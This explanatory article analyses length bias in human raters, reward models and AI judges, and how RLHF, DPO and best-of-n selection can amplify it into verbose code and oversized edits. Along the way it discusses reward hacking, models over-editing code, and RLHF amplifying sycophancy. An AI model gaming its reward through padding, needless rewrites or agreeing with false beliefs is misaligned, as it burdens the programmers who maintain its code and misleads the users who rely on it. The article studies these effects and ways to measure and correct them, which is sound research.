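# Length bias in reward models and preference data as a source of verbose code

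## What is length bias, and how could it make code longer?

Length bias is a tendency to favour the longer of two answers by more than its extra content is worth to the user. Researchers have looked for it in people who compare language models' answers, in the scoring models that developers train on those comparisons, and in language models that act as judges. Developers use all three to decide what a new language model should learn to produce, so length bias in any of them can pass to the new model.

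Language models often write more code than a task needs, and programmers have to read, test and maintain the excess. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had 15 coding agents (language models that write and run code on their own) extend their own programs step by step. The share of redundant or duplicated lines in these programs was 2.3 times as high as in 473 open-source Python repositories. But *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies on improving the quality of generated code, cites a comparison in which the models' programs were shorter than the reference solutions, though more complicated. The problem to explain is therefore unneeded code, which a line count only approximates.

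### Two answers to one request

Suppose a programmer asks for a Python function that returns the average of the numbers above a cutoff, or `None` if there are none. One answer consists of a sentence of explanation and three lines of code:

```python
def mean_above(values, cutoff):
    kept = [v for v in values if v > cutoff]
    return sum(kept) / len(kept) if kept else None
```

Another answer wraps the same calculation in a class, checks the inputs and adds docstrings, which are descriptions inside the code:

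```python
class ThresholdAverager:
    """Compute the average of the numbers above a cutoff."""

    def __init__(self, cutoff):
        """Store the cutoff after checking its type."""
        if not isinstance(cutoff, (int, float)):
            raise TypeError("cutoff must be a number")
        self.cutoff = cutoff

    def compute(self, values):
        """Return the average, or None if no number qualifies."""
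        if values is None:
            raise ValueError("values must not be None")
        kept = []
        for value in values:
            if not isinstance(value, (int, float)):
                raise TypeError("every value must be a number")
            if value > self.cutoff:
                kept.append(value)
        if len(kept) == 0:
            return None
        return sum(kept) / len(kept)


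def mean_above(values, cutoff):
    """Return the average of the numbers above the cutoff."""
    return ThresholdAverager(cutoff).compute(values)
```

This program has 200 words below it on how it works and how one might extend it. The request has three tests: the numbers 1, 5 and 9 with a cutoff of 4 must give 7, the numbers 1 and 2 with the same cutoff must give `None`, and an empty list must also give `None`. Both programs pass. One has 3 lines and the other has 23, not counting blank lines.

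### How a choice becomes training

A rater who reads both answers and picks one has produced a preference pair: two answers to the same request, one chosen and one rejected. Developers collect many such pairs and train a reward model on them, a model that gives any answer a numerical score. To get from scores to choices they commonly use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking competitors by their results against each other. If the first answer has score a and the second has score b, then

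P(first preferred) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(b − a))

The formula gives 50% for equal scores, 73% for a lead of one point, and 88% for a lead of two points. Training uses it in reverse, adjusting the reward model until the scores make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, *Direct Preference Optimization*, 2023). This calculation includes only the choices, not the reasons for them. If raters chose the 23-line program in 60% of pairs like the one above, the best-fitting lead would be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points, whether they valued the input checks or were merely impressed by its length.

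Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Developers usually subtract from this score a penalty for drifting from the starting model, because the reward model's scores are reliable only for answers similar to those in its training data. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty.

Rafailov and colleagues proposed direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO makes the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one, measuring both against the starting model, and makes the largest corrections where the language model currently ranks the two in the wrong order. It still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with a ratio of probabilities in place of the score, and any bias towards length in the pairs remains.

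Human comparisons are expensive, so developers often replace the human rater with an AI judge, a language model asked which of two answers is better. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (Saito, Wataoka and colleagues, 2023) puts the cost of an AI comparison at about 5 cents, a fifteenth of an estimate for a human comparison.

Developers can also train models on code with a test-based reward, which needs no judge of quality. It depends only on whether the program passes its tests, so the two programs above receive the same reward. Developers often pair this reward with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to one request and scores each against the others. The usual measure of success is pass@1, the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt.

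### When a liking for longer answers is a bias

Picking the 23-line program doesn't by itself show that a rater has length bias. The function might receive data from strangers, in which case a clear error message about a stray text value would save an hour of searching. For someone doing a quick calculation, the same checks are clutter. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (Mittal, Shar and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case from code editing in which the developer chose the answer with less error handling and more comments, and an AI judge chose the other one. The value of extra content depends on who asked and why, so it is hard to identify length bias from a single choice.

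Earlier definitions also distinguished length from quality. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) used the name verbosity bias for an AI judge's preference for long answers even when they are less clear or less accurate than short ones. Kim, Oh and Lee, in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, write of reward models "conflating verbosity with quality". But quality is hard to measure separately from length. Saito and colleagues found that GPT-4 tended to pick the longer of two pieces of creative writing, but acknowledged that the longer pieces might have been better, so they compared GPT-4's choices with people's. That comparison can show that a judge prefers longer answers more strongly than people do, but it cannot detect a bias that people and the judge share.

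*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits the quality that a judge perceives into desirability, which covers qualities like correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and information mass, which grows with length. When the researchers repeated an answer's text three times, which added no information, the result lost to the original more often than it won. When they asked for detail, the detailed answers beat the ordinary ones, which beat the concise ones. So the judge was mostly responding to information, which longer answers usually contain more of. This doesn't justify the preference for longer code, because the class in the example contains more information than the three-line function, but the programmer didn't ask for any of the additional information.

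A stricter test keeps the substance fixed and varies the length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) does this with school mathematics questions, using a correct answer of about 171 words, a wrong one of about 184, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. An unbiased reward model should rank the correct answer above the wrong one equally often, whether or not the correct answer is padded. Under this standard, scores can still correlate with length across all answers, as long as length makes no difference between equally correct ones. Several newer reward models showed the opposite bias and gave padded answers lower scores, sometimes below those of wrong answers.

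*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) suggests that an AI judge can recognise a complete answer and still give credit for padding. Five judges compared 50 pairs of answers in which one was about 2.8 times as long as the other but had the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer broke off early and the longer one was better. All five judges picked the complete answer in at least 88% of these truncated pairs. They disagreed on the padded pairs, where Llama 3.3-70B favoured the longer answer by 44 percentage points and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the shorter by 12.

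These designs suggest that a remedy should not force the correlation between score and length to zero, since people often have good reason to rate a fuller answer higher and sometimes ask for one. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) concedes this about its own approach. For code, the clean comparison would be between two programs that behave identically, one of which has redundant lines. Orlanski and colleagues' measure of verbosity comes close to identifying such lines. It counts lines that match any of 137 patterns of wasteful code or duplicate other code, then divides by the length of the program, without considering the tests. The long program builds a list by hand where a one-line filter would do, which is the kind of waste the measure is meant to count. Input checks are harder to classify because they change what the program does with bad data.

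### Response length, code length and edit size

"Longer" can mean at least three things when an answer contains a program. Response length covers the whole answer, including explanation and code. Code length covers only the program, measured in lines or in tokens, the small units that models divide text into. Edit size is how much code a change adds, removes or replaces in an existing program.

Suppose the three-line function is already in use but has `>=` where it should have `>`, and the programmer asks for a fix. All four of these answers repair it:

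| Answer | Explanation | Code length after the fix | Edit size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change `>=` to `>` | One sentence | 3 lines | 1 line replaced |
| Make the same change and discuss it | 200 words | 3 lines | 1 line replaced |
| Rename the variables and rewrite the filter | One sentence | 3 lines | 3 lines replaced |
| Substitute the class | One sentence | 23 lines | 2 lines removed, 22 added |

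The discussion makes the response longer but doesn't change the program. Renaming the variables triples the size of the edit without adding lines to the program. Only the class increases all three measures. A study that records only response length could not distinguish the class from the discussion, although they are very different outcomes for the person who maintains the program.

Much of a long answer can fall outside the program the user needs. *Babbling Suppression* (2026) tested ten models on function-writing tasks in Python and Java. The models typically wrote the correct function first, then added explanations, usage examples, alternative versions and test cases. Some of these additions are code, so even code length depends on whether one counts only the requested function or all the code in the answer. Length also varies by setting. In Mittal and colleagues' data, the median chat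 answer was about ten times as long as the median requested edit and about fifty times as long as the median completion inside a code editor. Chat leaves far more room for prose, and a preference for length in chat does not necessarily carry over to the editor.

Edit size should be counted separately because a reviewer has to inspect every changed line, and *PreciseCoder* (2026) ties that work to the size of the edit rather than the size of the bug. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) define over-editing as a working repair that changes more code than the minimal fix requires. In their opening example, which resembles the fourth row of the table, a function needed one corrected line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input validation, type conversion and the handling of missing values, and the result passed the same five tests as the one-line fix. Among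 the models that passed on all five attempts, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60, so the task did not require a large edit.

To measure unnecessary edits, Zhu and colleagues count the tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn the broken program into the model's repaired version, then divide by the length of the longer program. They then subtract the same figure for the known minimal fix. A score of zero means the model changed no more than necessary. The measure ignores comments, so adding them to the code doesn't raise the score.

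### Four claims and a rival explanation

Length bias offers one account of how all this surplus arises. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, tell its first part for ordinary text: raters find complex answers hard to assess and may take length as a sign of thoroughness, the reward model absorbs the pattern, and training then lengthens the output because length is easier to supply than quality. To explain verbose code, the account needs four claims to hold:

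1. Raters favour length. Between answers of equal worth, they choose the longer one more often.
2. Reward models learn this preference, and give padding a higher score even when the substance is the same.
3. Training amplifies it, so that a mild lean in the scores becomes a large increase in response length.
4. The extra length lands in the code, and not only in the prose around it.

Each claim could be false even if the others are true. The first might be true of the general public but not of programmers, who have to work with the code they accept. Even if the first three are true, the explanation might grow to a page while the function stays at three lines. Kadam's review names the length bias of RLHF as a plausible contributor to verbose code, but adds that nobody had directly studied its effect on code quality. The fourth claim therefore most needs evidence, and studies of chat cannot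 provide it.

The rival explanation, which doesn't depend on raters, is that test-based rewards don't penalize length. Such a reward is the same for the 3-line program and the 23-line one. It may also favor longer programs if rewriting much of the code is an easier way to pass the tests than finding the faulty line. Training runs in both *QiMeng-PRepair* (2026) and *PreciseCoder* produced larger edits when the reward counted only correctness.

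Both explanations can be true of the same model, since a developer can train it on both preference pairs and tests. Length-controlled training tries to remove the effect of length from the reward or the preference data, so it should shorten programs only as far as human or AI preferences made them long. A length penalty, which lowers the training reward for longer output or larger edits, can counter either cause. It can also lead the model to omit lines that the program needs, so any report of shorter code must also give pass@1.

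## Do human raters and reward models favour longer answers?

Researchers have tested the claims about raters and reward models mostly on prose, beginning with summaries. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon and colleagues (2020) trained language models on people's choices between summaries, and the models came to write longer summaries than the reference ones. Raters preferred the extra length, at least within the task's limit of 24 to 48 tokens. To find out how much of the models' success came from length, the researchers fitted a logistic regression that predicted the odds of a rater's choice from the model behind each summary and the logarithm of the ratio between the two lengths. Setting the length term to zero gives the predicted preference between two summaries of equal length. This control reduced the measured gain, but the model trained on human feedback still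 beat one trained only to imitate reference summaries, whatever the length.

Stiennon and colleagues did not treat the raters' preference for longer summaries as a mistake. A longer summary can cover more of the original, and whether that is worth the extra words depends on the reader. *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) addressed length in its instructions to raters. When comparing a 100-token summary with a 200-token one, raters had to imagine that the writers had budgets of 100 and 200 tokens, and say which writer had used the budget better. Length then had an insignificant effect on judged quality. Raters who are asked only which answer is better have to decide for themselves how much an extra sentence is worth.

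In chat, the concern shifted from raters to reward models. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on conversations that Anthropic had collected to teach helpfulness and harmlessness. They used it to score 4,000 outputs of a chat model and found a strong positive correlation between score and length. They saw this as a shortcut. Length is easy to learn, so if annotators tend to prefer long answers, a reward model can predict many of their choices without learning what makes an answer helpful. The correlation fits that explanation, but it could also have arisen because the chat model's longer outputs really were more helpful.

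### What people choose

Hu and colleagues found that chosen answers were generally longer than rejected ones in 14 widely used preference datasets, as Singhal and colleagues had reported for preference data. Hu and colleagues attribute the gap to human labelling, but not all 14 datasets record human choices. In one, GPT-4 wrote the chosen answers to replace the originals. Another pairs ChatGPT's answers with those of human experts. In such data, a difference in length may only show that one kind of author writes more.

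Their own experiment with 25 professionals and researchers from the technology industry gives better evidence. The participants compared GPT-4's ordinary answers with answers it had written under an instruction to be concise or detailed. The concise answers won 10.8% of the comparisons and the detailed ones won 61.6%. When GPT-4 was the judge, the figures were 16.0% and 65.8%, so people chose the concise answers slightly less often than GPT-4 did. The researchers then matched each answer with a reference answer in the same 200-word range. The concise answers now won 29.6% of the human comparisons, so about half of their shortfall from 50% had come from being compared with longer answers.

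These participants judged answers to other people's questions, whereas voters in an arena judge answers to their own. An arena is a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 decisive votes from Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government. By a rough keyword count, about 7% of the votes concerned requests for code.

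They estimated the effect of length with a method called style control. An ordinary arena ranking uses the Bradley–Terry formula with one score for each language model. If a model writes long answers and wins often, its score takes all the credit. Style control adds a term for the difference between the two answers in front of the voter:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), where s = β_A − β_B + γ × d

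Here β_A and β_B are the scores of the two models, and d is how much longer A's answer is than B's, measured in standard deviations (the typical size of such differences). The fit can estimate the scores and γ together because a model's answer is sometimes longer than its opponent's and sometimes shorter. If voters pick a model more often when its answer is the longer one, γ is positive. Ranking the models by β alone then gives an adjusted leaderboard, much as Stiennon and colleagues compared summaries at equal length. In practice the formula has one such term for each feature, including bold text, lists, headers and variety of vocabulary.

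An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival had 8.3% higher odds of winning. Between two otherwise equal models, that means the longer answer wins 52% of the time. The association was stronger for bold text (11.0%) and variety of vocabulary (16.8%). The figure for length depends on which other features are in the formula. One of them, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, falls automatically as a text grows, so it probably accounts for part of the effect of length. The estimate for length was lower, at 5.0%, among votes on randomly paired models.

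The association between length and winning was also much stronger among short answers than among long ones. Among answers below the median length, one standard deviation of extra length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, which is a win rate of about 59% between equally strong models. Above the median, the increase in odds was only 6.3%.

This difference may explain why another study found a much stronger effect. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people from many countries rated 29,347 answers by 21 models. Up to four models answered the same prompt, and the participant scored each answer from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues compared answers within each conversation, so differences between prompts or between generous and strict raters could not affect the result. They also controlled for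 which model wrote each answer and the answer's position on the screen.

Of the 12 features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. One standard deviation of extra length went with a rating 5.56 points higher, compared with 3.69 points for relevance to the prompt and 1.93 for lists and headings. Participants had earlier rated the importance of qualities such as factuality, helpfulness and safety, but were not asked about length.

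The median answer was 57 words in PRISM and 691 tokens in the French arena. A second paragraph may well add something the user wanted to a 57-word answer, but another paragraph has less to add once an answer fills a page. Hu and colleagues found a similar curve with GPT-4 as judge. Answers averaging 146 words won 21% of comparisons against ordinary answers of about 364 words. The win rate was 71% for answers averaging 708 words, but fell to 67% at 913 words.

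People also differ in how much they reward length. Chen and colleagues estimated that length had an average weight of 0.23 on a standardised scale, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between participants. If individual weights follow a normal curve, about one person in eleven rewards shorter answers. In written feedback, 24% of participants asked for longer or more detailed answers at least once, and 7% asked for shorter ones. Those who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ratings, which suggests that the ratings partly reflect real differences in taste. The weight was also higher for long prompts and controversial topics. A reward model trained on all these people's choices, without data on who made them, can adjust to the request but not to the minority who want shorter answers.

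### Bias or information?

None of these figures measures length bias, because none separates the effect of length from the value of the extra content. In PRISM, participants perceived longer answers as more factual and informative, and as covering more viewpoints. Those answers may have contained more facts, or participants may have taken length as a sign of knowledge, as Wang and colleagues suggest raters do when an answer is hard to assess. Chen and colleagues had no independent check of the facts in each answer, so the ratings are consistent with both explanations.

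Zilinskas and colleagues looked for evidence outside the votes. If presentation merely sways voters, removing its effect should bring the ranking closer to tests of ability that involve no voting. With all the measured features in the formula, the adjustment moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. On the arena's live leaderboard, which uses its own version of style control, GPT-5.3 rose from 47th to first and Mistral Medium fell from second to 28th.

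But the adjusted rankings did not agree better with the tests. The main comparison was with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and covered 38 of the models. Its correlation with the unadjusted ranking was 0.717. The correlation was 0.703 after adjusting for formatting alone, a difference well within the range of chance, and 0.635 after adjusting for length and language as well. Models that voters preferred tended to use more formatting, so the adjustment may remove some real differences in quality along with the bias.

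This result counts against treating the whole effect of length as bias. It is weaker evidence that the long answers deserved their votes, because a benchmark of hard problems doesn't measure whether a simple question needed 700 words. If the more capable models are also more long-winded, a ranking that rewards long-windedness will still agree with the benchmarks.

Hu and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge and found that it preferred detailed answers to ordinary ones but did not favour every kind of long answer. They also prompted for long answers full of broad, unrelated details, while keeping the measured amount of information close to that of ordinary answers. GPT-4 preferred the ordinary answers to these by a wide margin.

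### What reward models learn

Hu and colleagues also used ten reward models to score the concise, ordinary and detailed answers. All ten scored the detailed answers highest and the concise ones lowest, with average scores of 1.16 for concise answers, 3.23 for ordinary ones and 4.09 for detailed ones. The gap between concise and ordinary answers was more than twice the gap between ordinary and detailed ones. These averages are only a rough guide, because each reward model has its own scale. The human participants ranked the three kinds of answer in the same order, so the scores don't show that reward models favour length more than people do.

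To test that, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. For length, they took 100 one-sentence questions from an arena and had a language model make an answer to each wordier. They then had each wordy version rewritten plainly and compared the two rewrites, so that both would have any side effects of rewriting. Three people judged each pair by majority vote. The researchers built similar pairs for lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness, and compared the human verdicts with those of four reward models and three AI judges.

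The models favoured the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs. They favoured lists much more strongly, in 89.5% of pairs, but the reward models disagreed with the human majority on lists in only about 15% of cases, because people liked lists too. The reward models disagreed with people substantially more often on length, which was also one of the two features on which the AI judges departed most from human preferences. Averaged over all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

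The correlations, again averaged over the five features, show the same pattern. People were slightly less likely to choose the version with more of a feature (a correlation of −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to choose it (+0.36).

Bharadwaj and colleagues traced part of this to the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. That preference is small, but the reward models disagreed with people on the jargon pairs more than half the time. A reward model may therefore learn a weak pattern from its data and apply it too widely, although this example concerns jargon, not length.

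The length pairs have a weakness because it is hard to add words without adding content. In the published example, a sentence saying regular exercise is good for the heart, muscles and stress becomes one that recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions the stress hormone cortisol. Some readers would call that an improvement. The comparison with human verdicts helps because people saw the same additions and could reward any they found useful.

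More recent figures for reward models are smaller. For *PiKa*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2025) built a training dataset by generating several answers to each prompt and letting a reward model choose among them. To check for length bias, they examined 5,000 prompts with five answers each. The chosen answers averaged 5,343 characters, 7.5% more than the 4,969 for rejected answers. The reward model picked the longest of the five for 30.8% of prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. The correlation between length and score was 0.31, so length accounts for about a tenth of the variation in scores. Yin and colleagues conclude that length was not the dominant factor. These figures don't measure human raters' preferences, because the reward model made all the choices.

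### Padding a correct answer

Fein and colleagues tested for length bias directly by padding solutions of known correctness to the school mathematics problems described earlier. Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, wrote all the solutions, including the padded versions. The table gives the share of problems on which each of five reward models scored the correct solution above the incorrect one. The incorrect solution was the same in both columns.

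| Reward model | Correct solution concise | Correct solution padded | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, chose the correct solution 49.5% of the time when the two solutions were about equally long, which is no better than chance. Padding the correct solutions raised this to 83.7% because the reward model gave higher scores to longer text, not because it had become better at mathematics. If the researchers had padded the wrong solutions instead, it would probably have chosen those.

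The four newer reward models could identify correct solutions, but all did so less reliably when those solutions were padded. AllenAI-Llama-8B went from choosing the correct solution four times in five to little better than chance. Fein and colleagues point out that these models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose answers, and think that this went too far. It is reasonable to score a padded solution below a concise one, since the padding only takes up the reader's time, but harder to defend scoring it below a wrong one. Some of the drop could also come from mistakes in the padded solutions, because a small model rewrote them at three times the length and had many chances to introduce errors. School mathematics is also an unusual case, because a solution rarely needs more than a few lines.

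A positive correlation between a reward model's scores and answer length does not necessarily mean that the model prefers longer wording. Yin and colleagues used Skywork-Llama-8B as the default reward model in building their dataset, where longer answers tended to score higher. Fein and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.27 between Skywork-Llama-8B's scores and length on a broad benchmark of chat, reasoning and safety questions, compared with 0.61 for DeBERTa. But when the solution to a problem stayed the same and only the wording grew, Skywork-Llama-8B chose the correct solution less often.

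The two findings are compatible if longer answers in ordinary data tend to be better. Pooling answers to different prompts can also increase the correlation between score and length, because some prompts call for answers that are both longer and better. When Fein and colleagues compared 64 answers to each prompt in a set of general requests, the correlation within a prompt averaged only 0.10 in absolute value across the five reward models.

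A developer who saw only the pooled correlation might add a length penalty to a reward model that already penalises padding too heavily. A reward model could also favour padding and still show a correlation near zero, if the longer answers in the sample happened to be worse.

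## How does training turn a mild preference for length into much longer output?

Most of the human preferences for length described so far are slight. In the French arena, an answer one standard deviation longer than its rival won about 52% of the time when the two models were otherwise equal. A language model that copied its raters' choices in those proportions would write the longer of two equally good answers only slightly more than half the time. RLHF instead trains the model to produce high-scoring answers, so a slightly higher score for longer answers can lead it to write the longer one nearly every time.

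### How 55% becomes 88% or 98%

Suppose raters compare the 3-line and 23-line programs from the first section, find them equally good, and pick the longer one 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the best-fitting reward model scores the longer program higher by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20 points.

RLHF then looks for the probabilities p(y), one for each possible answer y, that maximise

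average reward − β × KL, where KL = Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / p₀(y))

Here p₀ is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give every answer the same probability and grows as they move apart. The best solution is

p*(y) = p₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and put the result into the objective, which becomes β ln Z minus β times the divergence between p and p*. The first term is fixed. The second is smallest, at zero, when p equals p*.

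For two programs, Z cancels out:

odds of the longer program after training = odds before training × exp(0.20/β)

If the starting model writes each program half the time, its average program is 13 lines long. At β = 0.1, the odds of writing the longer program rise from 1 to about 7.4, so the trained model writes it 88% of the time and the average grows to about 21 lines. At β = 0.05, the trained model writes the longer program 98% of the time, and the average grows to nearly 23 lines.

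*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) expresses the same result in terms of votes. Training multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the raters' votes, here 55 to 45, raised to the power 1/β. The model would reproduce the raters' split only at β = 1. The paper puts typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, so the power is between 10 and 100. At β = 0.1, an 80% majority already becomes 99.9999%. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that with no penalty at all, the best policy always gives the top-scoring answer, however small its lead.

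The starting model still matters. This table shows how often the trained model writes the longer program, for the same 55% preference:

| β | Starting share 50% | Starting share 10% | Starting share 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 12% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 88% | 45% | 7% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 86% | 36% |

The shares are best read as describing two kinds of program, not two exact texts. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) points out that the probabilities of two particular answers usually differ enormously, especially when one answer is much longer. Any specific 23-line program is improbable, but there are so many of them that their combined probability can be large.

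### Picking the best of several answers

A developer can also use a reward model without further training. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers to a request and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If the answers are equally good and the reward model scores long ones even slightly higher, a short answer wins only when all n are short. When each answer has a 50% chance of being long, the winner is long with probability 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is 75% for two answers, 94% for four and 99.6% for eight. When each has only a 10% chance of being long, the probability for eight answers is still 57%.

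This formula doesn't depend on the size of the lead because, when candidates tie on quality, even the smallest difference decides the winner. The result is fragile because it relies on that tie. If scores also vary with quality, with a standard deviation of one point, and length adds 0.20 points, the best of eight candidates is long only about 57% of the time, and the best of 64 only a little over 60%, since a good short answer often beats a mediocre long one.

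By contrast, if quality varies in the same way among long and short programs, the RLHF optimum multiplies the weight of both groups by the same factor, so the 88% doesn't change. Real training may not reach that optimum, but it tends to move the model further than best-of-n selection does. The divergence under best-of-n can't exceed ln n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for 64 candidates, whereas *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reports much higher values under RLHF.

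### Where the assumptions fail

The calculation relies on three assumptions that don't strictly hold in practice: training finds the exact optimum, long and short answers are equally good, and the reward model's scores remain meaningful for answers unlike those the raters saw.

Training runs are finite, and the language model can't adjust the probability of every answer independently. The value of β alone is also a poor guide to how strong the pressure is. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reward Bias Substitution* that multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect as dividing β by it. The same β can therefore constrain training tightly with one reward model and loosely with another. The figures of 88% and 98% apply to a reward model whose scores fit the raters' choices exactly on the Bradley–Terry scale.

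Unequal quality can strengthen the effect or reverse it. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general rule for any measurable trait of an answer. Applied to length, it reads:

change in average length = Cov(length, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the starting model's own answers to one prompt. Length rises if the longer answers tend to get more weight and falls if they tend to get less. When the pressure is weak, the right-hand side is approximately Cov(length, r)/β, so the sign of the covariance between length and reward determines whether length rises or falls. The correlation among answers to the same prompt therefore matters more than the correlation pooled across prompts.

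Strong training can make long programs more common even when they score slightly lower on average than short ones. Suppose one in ten of the long programs has an obvious fault and wins only 10% of its comparisons with short ones, while the rest still win 55%. Long programs then score about 0.04 points lower on average, and very weak training would make them a little rarer. At β = 0.1, however, the model almost entirely stops writing the faulty programs and writes the other long ones 87% of the time, so penalizing faulty long code doesn't stop long code from displacing good short code.

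Shapira and colleagues tested their rule on sycophancy, meaning agreement with a user's false belief, but not on length. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. Reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average for 30–40% of the questions. Best-of-n selection then made agreement more common on those questions and rarer on the others, as predicted.

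The assumption about unfamiliar answers is the most troublesome. Suppose the reward model has learned to add 0.20 points for 20 more lines, and the language model can also write a 43-line program, a length no rater ever saw. If the score keeps rising at the same rate, and the starting model is equally likely to write 3, 23 or 43 lines, then at β = 0.1 the trained model writes 43 lines 87% of the time. The raters might have hated such a program, but the reward model could not have learned that from their choices.

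### Three training runs

Most later discussion of length in RLHF is based on an experiment by Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) in *A Long Way to Go*. Earlier researchers had noticed that answers grew longer during RLHF but had mostly treated this as a side effect of the training algorithm. Singhal and colleagues asked how much of the improvement in reward came from the added length.

The researchers began with versions of Llama-7B, a small language model, that had already learned from examples how to answer requests. They applied RLHF with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm at the time, and a β of 0.04. The three datasets differed in task and in the source of their preferences. In WebGPT, people had compared long answers to open questions. For Stack, the researchers used upvotes to rank answers to technical questions on the Stack Exchange websites. RLCD consisted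 of conversations in which a language model had been told to write good and bad replies.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before RLHF, in tokens | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after RLHF, in tokens | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain due to longer answers | 98% | 47% | 73% |

The preference for length in WebGPT is almost the same as in the worked example, and training more than doubled the length of the answers. They might have grown further if the researchers had not cut off all outputs at 256 tokens. On Stack, the answers were already close to this limit before training, and their average length was at the limit afterward.

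Singhal and colleagues calculated the last row by sorting answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward before and after training within each bin. The gain within bins would have remained if the lengths had not changed, and the rest comes from the shift to longer answers. On WebGPT and Stack, the answers before and after training overlapped little in length, so these comparisons rest on few answers. The researchers repeated the analysis on runs with β three times as high for this reason. In those runs, length accounted for about 85% of the gain on WebGPT, 44% on Stack and 81% on RLCD.

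These shares describe what the reward model rewarded. They don't show that the extra text was worthless, since a longer answer can score higher because it contains more information.

### Length as the only reward

Singhal and colleagues then replaced the learned reward with a formula that looked at nothing but length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

The reward is highest when the answer reaches the target length, which the researchers set at 156 tokens for WebGPT, 250 for Stack and 120 for RLCD. They compared the results with ordinary RLHF and with a baseline that kept the longest of eight answers from the starting model. A panel of AI judges compared each method's answers with the starting model's. The table gives the share of comparisons each method won and the average length of its answers in tokens.

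| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with the learned reward | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| RLHF with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one trained on tens of thousands of comparisons. The researchers acknowledged that this may be partly because the AI judges favoured length. That can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT and RLCD the longest of eight answers was longer than the answers from the model trained on the length-only reward, but won less often. Removing the penalty for drifting from the starting model also made that model's answers longer but less successful in those two settings.

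Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetition and other strange text, so the easiest way to reach the target is to write a more descriptive answer. If so, some of the added length had value for the judges. The experiment is stronger evidence that these reward models learned little beyond length than that their preference for length was always mistaken.

### What slowed the growth

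The researchers tried to stop the growth at several points. During reinforcement learning they tripled β, rescaled the rewards, added a length penalty, or left overlong answers out of the updates. Tripling β reduced the average on WebGPT from 230 tokens to 120, but barely changed it on Stack and RLCD. The length penalty worked only on RLCD, where answers fell from 94 tokens to 72, because on the other two datasets the reward did not rise during training.

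Every successful run still produced longer answers than the starting model and earned less reward than ordinary RLHF. This fits the formula. If long answers score 0.20 points higher and the starting model writes long and short answers equally often, raising β from 0.04 to 0.12 only reduces the share of long answers from 99% to 84%.

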